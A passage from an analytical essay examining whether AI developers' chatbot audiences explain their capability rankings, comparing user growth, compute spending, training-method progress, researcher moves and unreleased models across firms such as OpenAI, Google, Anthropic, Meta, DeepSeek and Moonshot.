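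The critical value for thirteen developers is 0.560, so this result would be statistically significant, even though nothing about the original eight has changed. The start-ups have few users and weak models, possibly because they have little money, few chips and small research teams. The formula does not separate the effect of having few users from the effects of these other factors.

Placing Baidu last on both measures would raise the correlation with chatbot users from 0.02 to 0.32. Including more small developers can therefore make the correlation positive, and adding more big platforms can make it negative. Comparing developers with similar resources, such as Moonshot and the other Chinese developers, is more useful than enlarging the table.

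### Whether users or rank moved first

Following each developer over time avoids some of these problems, because many differences between companies stay the same from year to year. For seven of the developers, the table compares the audience before and after a notable rise in capability rank.

| Rise in rank | Audience beforehand | Audience afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 first, March 2023 | ChatGPT less than four months old | 400 million weekly by February 2025 |
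| DeepSeek: R1 close to o1, January 2025 | about 300,000 website visits a day | 97 million weekly at its peak |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro first, November 2025 | monthly users up about 30% since August | still growing in 2026 |
| Moonshot: K2 Thinking second, November 2025 | app users down 58% during the year | 10–100 million in June 2026, app and website |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 first, February 2026 | 1.3% of US daily app users | 16.6% in July |
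| Meta: recovery with Muse Spark, from April 2026 | about a billion for a year | daily users up 60% |
| xAI: Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Grok users up 31% in the three months to March | no figure |

Only Google and xAI had a clear rise in users shortly before a rise in rank. Google is the better case for the loop. Gemini gained users, and the average time people spent in its app more than doubled between March and November 2025, to about 11 minutes a day. But much of that growth came too late to have shaped a model that Google released in November. xAI's users had been increasing while Grok fell further behind, and Grok recovered after xAI used a larger model and data from Cursor.

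For DeepSeek and Anthropic, the order was clearly reversed, and the model improved before the user base grew. Meta's user base also grew after its model improved, although Meta redesigned the assistant at the same time. The seven cases were chosen because a developer's rank rose, so they can't show how often a user base grows without a rise in rank. This happened with DeepSeek in 2025 and with Gemini for much of 2026.

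Google's record for the year is the most useful, because its audience moved in one direction while its rank rose and fell. It began 2026 in third place. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 57 points to 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April Google was tied with Anthropic and OpenAI, and GPT-5.5 then broke the tie. Google was seventh in September, first in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 points, and third by 18 November.

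Google fell six places in the ranking in the summer and rose again in the autumn, but Gemini's audience did not shrink and recover by a corresponding amount. The cause must be something that can change within months, such as a delayed release, a new training method or a different set of tests. Having many users could still slowly improve all of Google's models a little, but the ranking is far too noisy to show it.

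### Computing power

Money and computing power, the most obvious rival explanation for who leads, don't match the capability ranking either. Meta expects to spend $130–145 billion on capital equipment in 2026, while Moonshot began the year with about $1.4 billion in cash. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 to Muse Wonder's 44 for Meta. Meta uses some of its machines to choose advertisements and videos, and Moonshot can rent chips instead of buying them, but these differences hardly account for a hundredfold gap in resources.

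Training compute would be a better measure than spending if outsiders knew it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

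A chip that performs 500 trillion useful operations a second would need about 6,300 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 25,000 such chips would need about three months. Meta, Google and xAI have far more hardware than that. Moonshot reportedly had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips. A single training run of the size Kaplan describes is therefore expensive but feasible for a mid-sized developer.

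A developer also needs computing power for experiments to decide what to train, most of which never become a product. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, the number of experiments a company can run may matter more than the size of its biggest model, and you couldn't work out that number from the model's parameter count or the cost of its final training run. This would help explain why the three developers above the 15-point gap all have very large amounts of computing power, although Meta and xAI also have it and rank below the gap.

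Computing power also affects scores after training, because a model can use more of it to reason for longer before answering. On version 5 of the Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at about ten times the cost per task. The lower score matches xAI's best result. Claude Fable 5.2, the overall leader, takes an average of 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task.

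No company could give answers at that price to hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. A mass audience creates pressure for cheap models, and Meta seems to have responded to it. Its Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14 per task. Every other model that scores at least 36 costs more, and Fable 5.2 costs over a hundred times as much. Most of the other models with the best score for their price come from OpenAI, which has the largest chatbot audience. The Index ranks developers by their best score at any price, so offering cheaper models doesn't improve their rank. A large user base may push a developer towards efficiency, and a ranking by capability alone may make this look like weakness.

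### Methods and researchers

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that such progress raises efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's needs about one-sixth as much training compute to reach the same result, and one six months ahead needs about 41% as much. Differences of this size could easily outweigh a modest benefit from user data.

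Training methods also seem to explain the timing of progress across the industry better than the loop does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it covers as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. April 2024 was also about when the first large collections of chatbot conversations would have reached new models, so the loop could explain the change too. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the clearest example of a reasoning model that outsiders can study, learned from problems that a program could check, and conversations with the public played no obvious part in its training.

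OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. The evaluation group METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

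ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by only about a third between February and September 2026, so it is an unlikely cause of a sevenfold acceleration. Ratings are even less likely, since developers use them in post-training and these figures describe pretraining. More computing power alone doesn't explain the acceleration well either, because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. Better methods are the most natural explanation. But the record covers only one company and one kind of text, and OpenAI could have found new uses for its conversation data in pretraining without announcing them.

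Good methods come from good researchers, but a developer's headcount is a poor guide to the quality of its methods. Moonshot has about 300 employees and Anthropic about 5,300, many of them in sales and support. Google and Meta have far more engineers than either. The timing of Meta's recovery is better evidence that researchers matter. It began less than a year after Meta recruited researchers from its rivals, which is about how long a new team might need to plan, train and test a model. Meta was also spending more on computers, so the recovery can't be attributed to the new researchers alone.

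A lead in methods tends to shrink because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and companies read one another's papers. This may be why the number of developers above 50 on the Index rose from two to six in the summer of 2026. Their user bases ranged from under 100 million for Moonshot to a billion for ChatGPT. Because companies with such different numbers of users made the same advance at nearly the same time, a shared cause is more plausible than six user bases each producing it separately.

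On the harder tests of version 5, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model quadrupled. Outsiders cannot tell whether the top developers have pulled ahead again using methods that have not yet spread, or whether the tests exposed a lead that already existed.

### Models the public cannot use

Capability rank counts only publicly available models, which may not include a developer's best. This partly explains Google's low position in September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it had still not appeared at the beginning of September. The ranking therefore compared rivals' flagships with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is from a line that Google designs for speed and low cost. It was Google's highest-ranked model and came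 tenth among all models.

Limited releases also make it harder to say which developer leads. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, Google had made it available only to selected users, so Google led that day only if those users count as the public. Meta's best score in early September also came from a preview that only its partners could use.

Developers may delay a release for many reasons, including safety tests, a shortage of chips and faults they want to fix. A company that releases everything quickly will therefore look stronger than an equally capable one that waits. This bias may differ between developers, and it could hide a real correlation between capability and number of users as easily as create a false one.

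Unreleased models also matter to the theory because the public has not used them. If a developer's unreleased models were far ahead of its released ones, that would show it can advance without waiting for customers' reactions to each model. Users could still have contributed, since the developer could have trained the unreleased models on conversations with earlier ones. Assessing users' contribution would require knowing how good the unreleased models are and what they were trained on, and companies publish very little about either.
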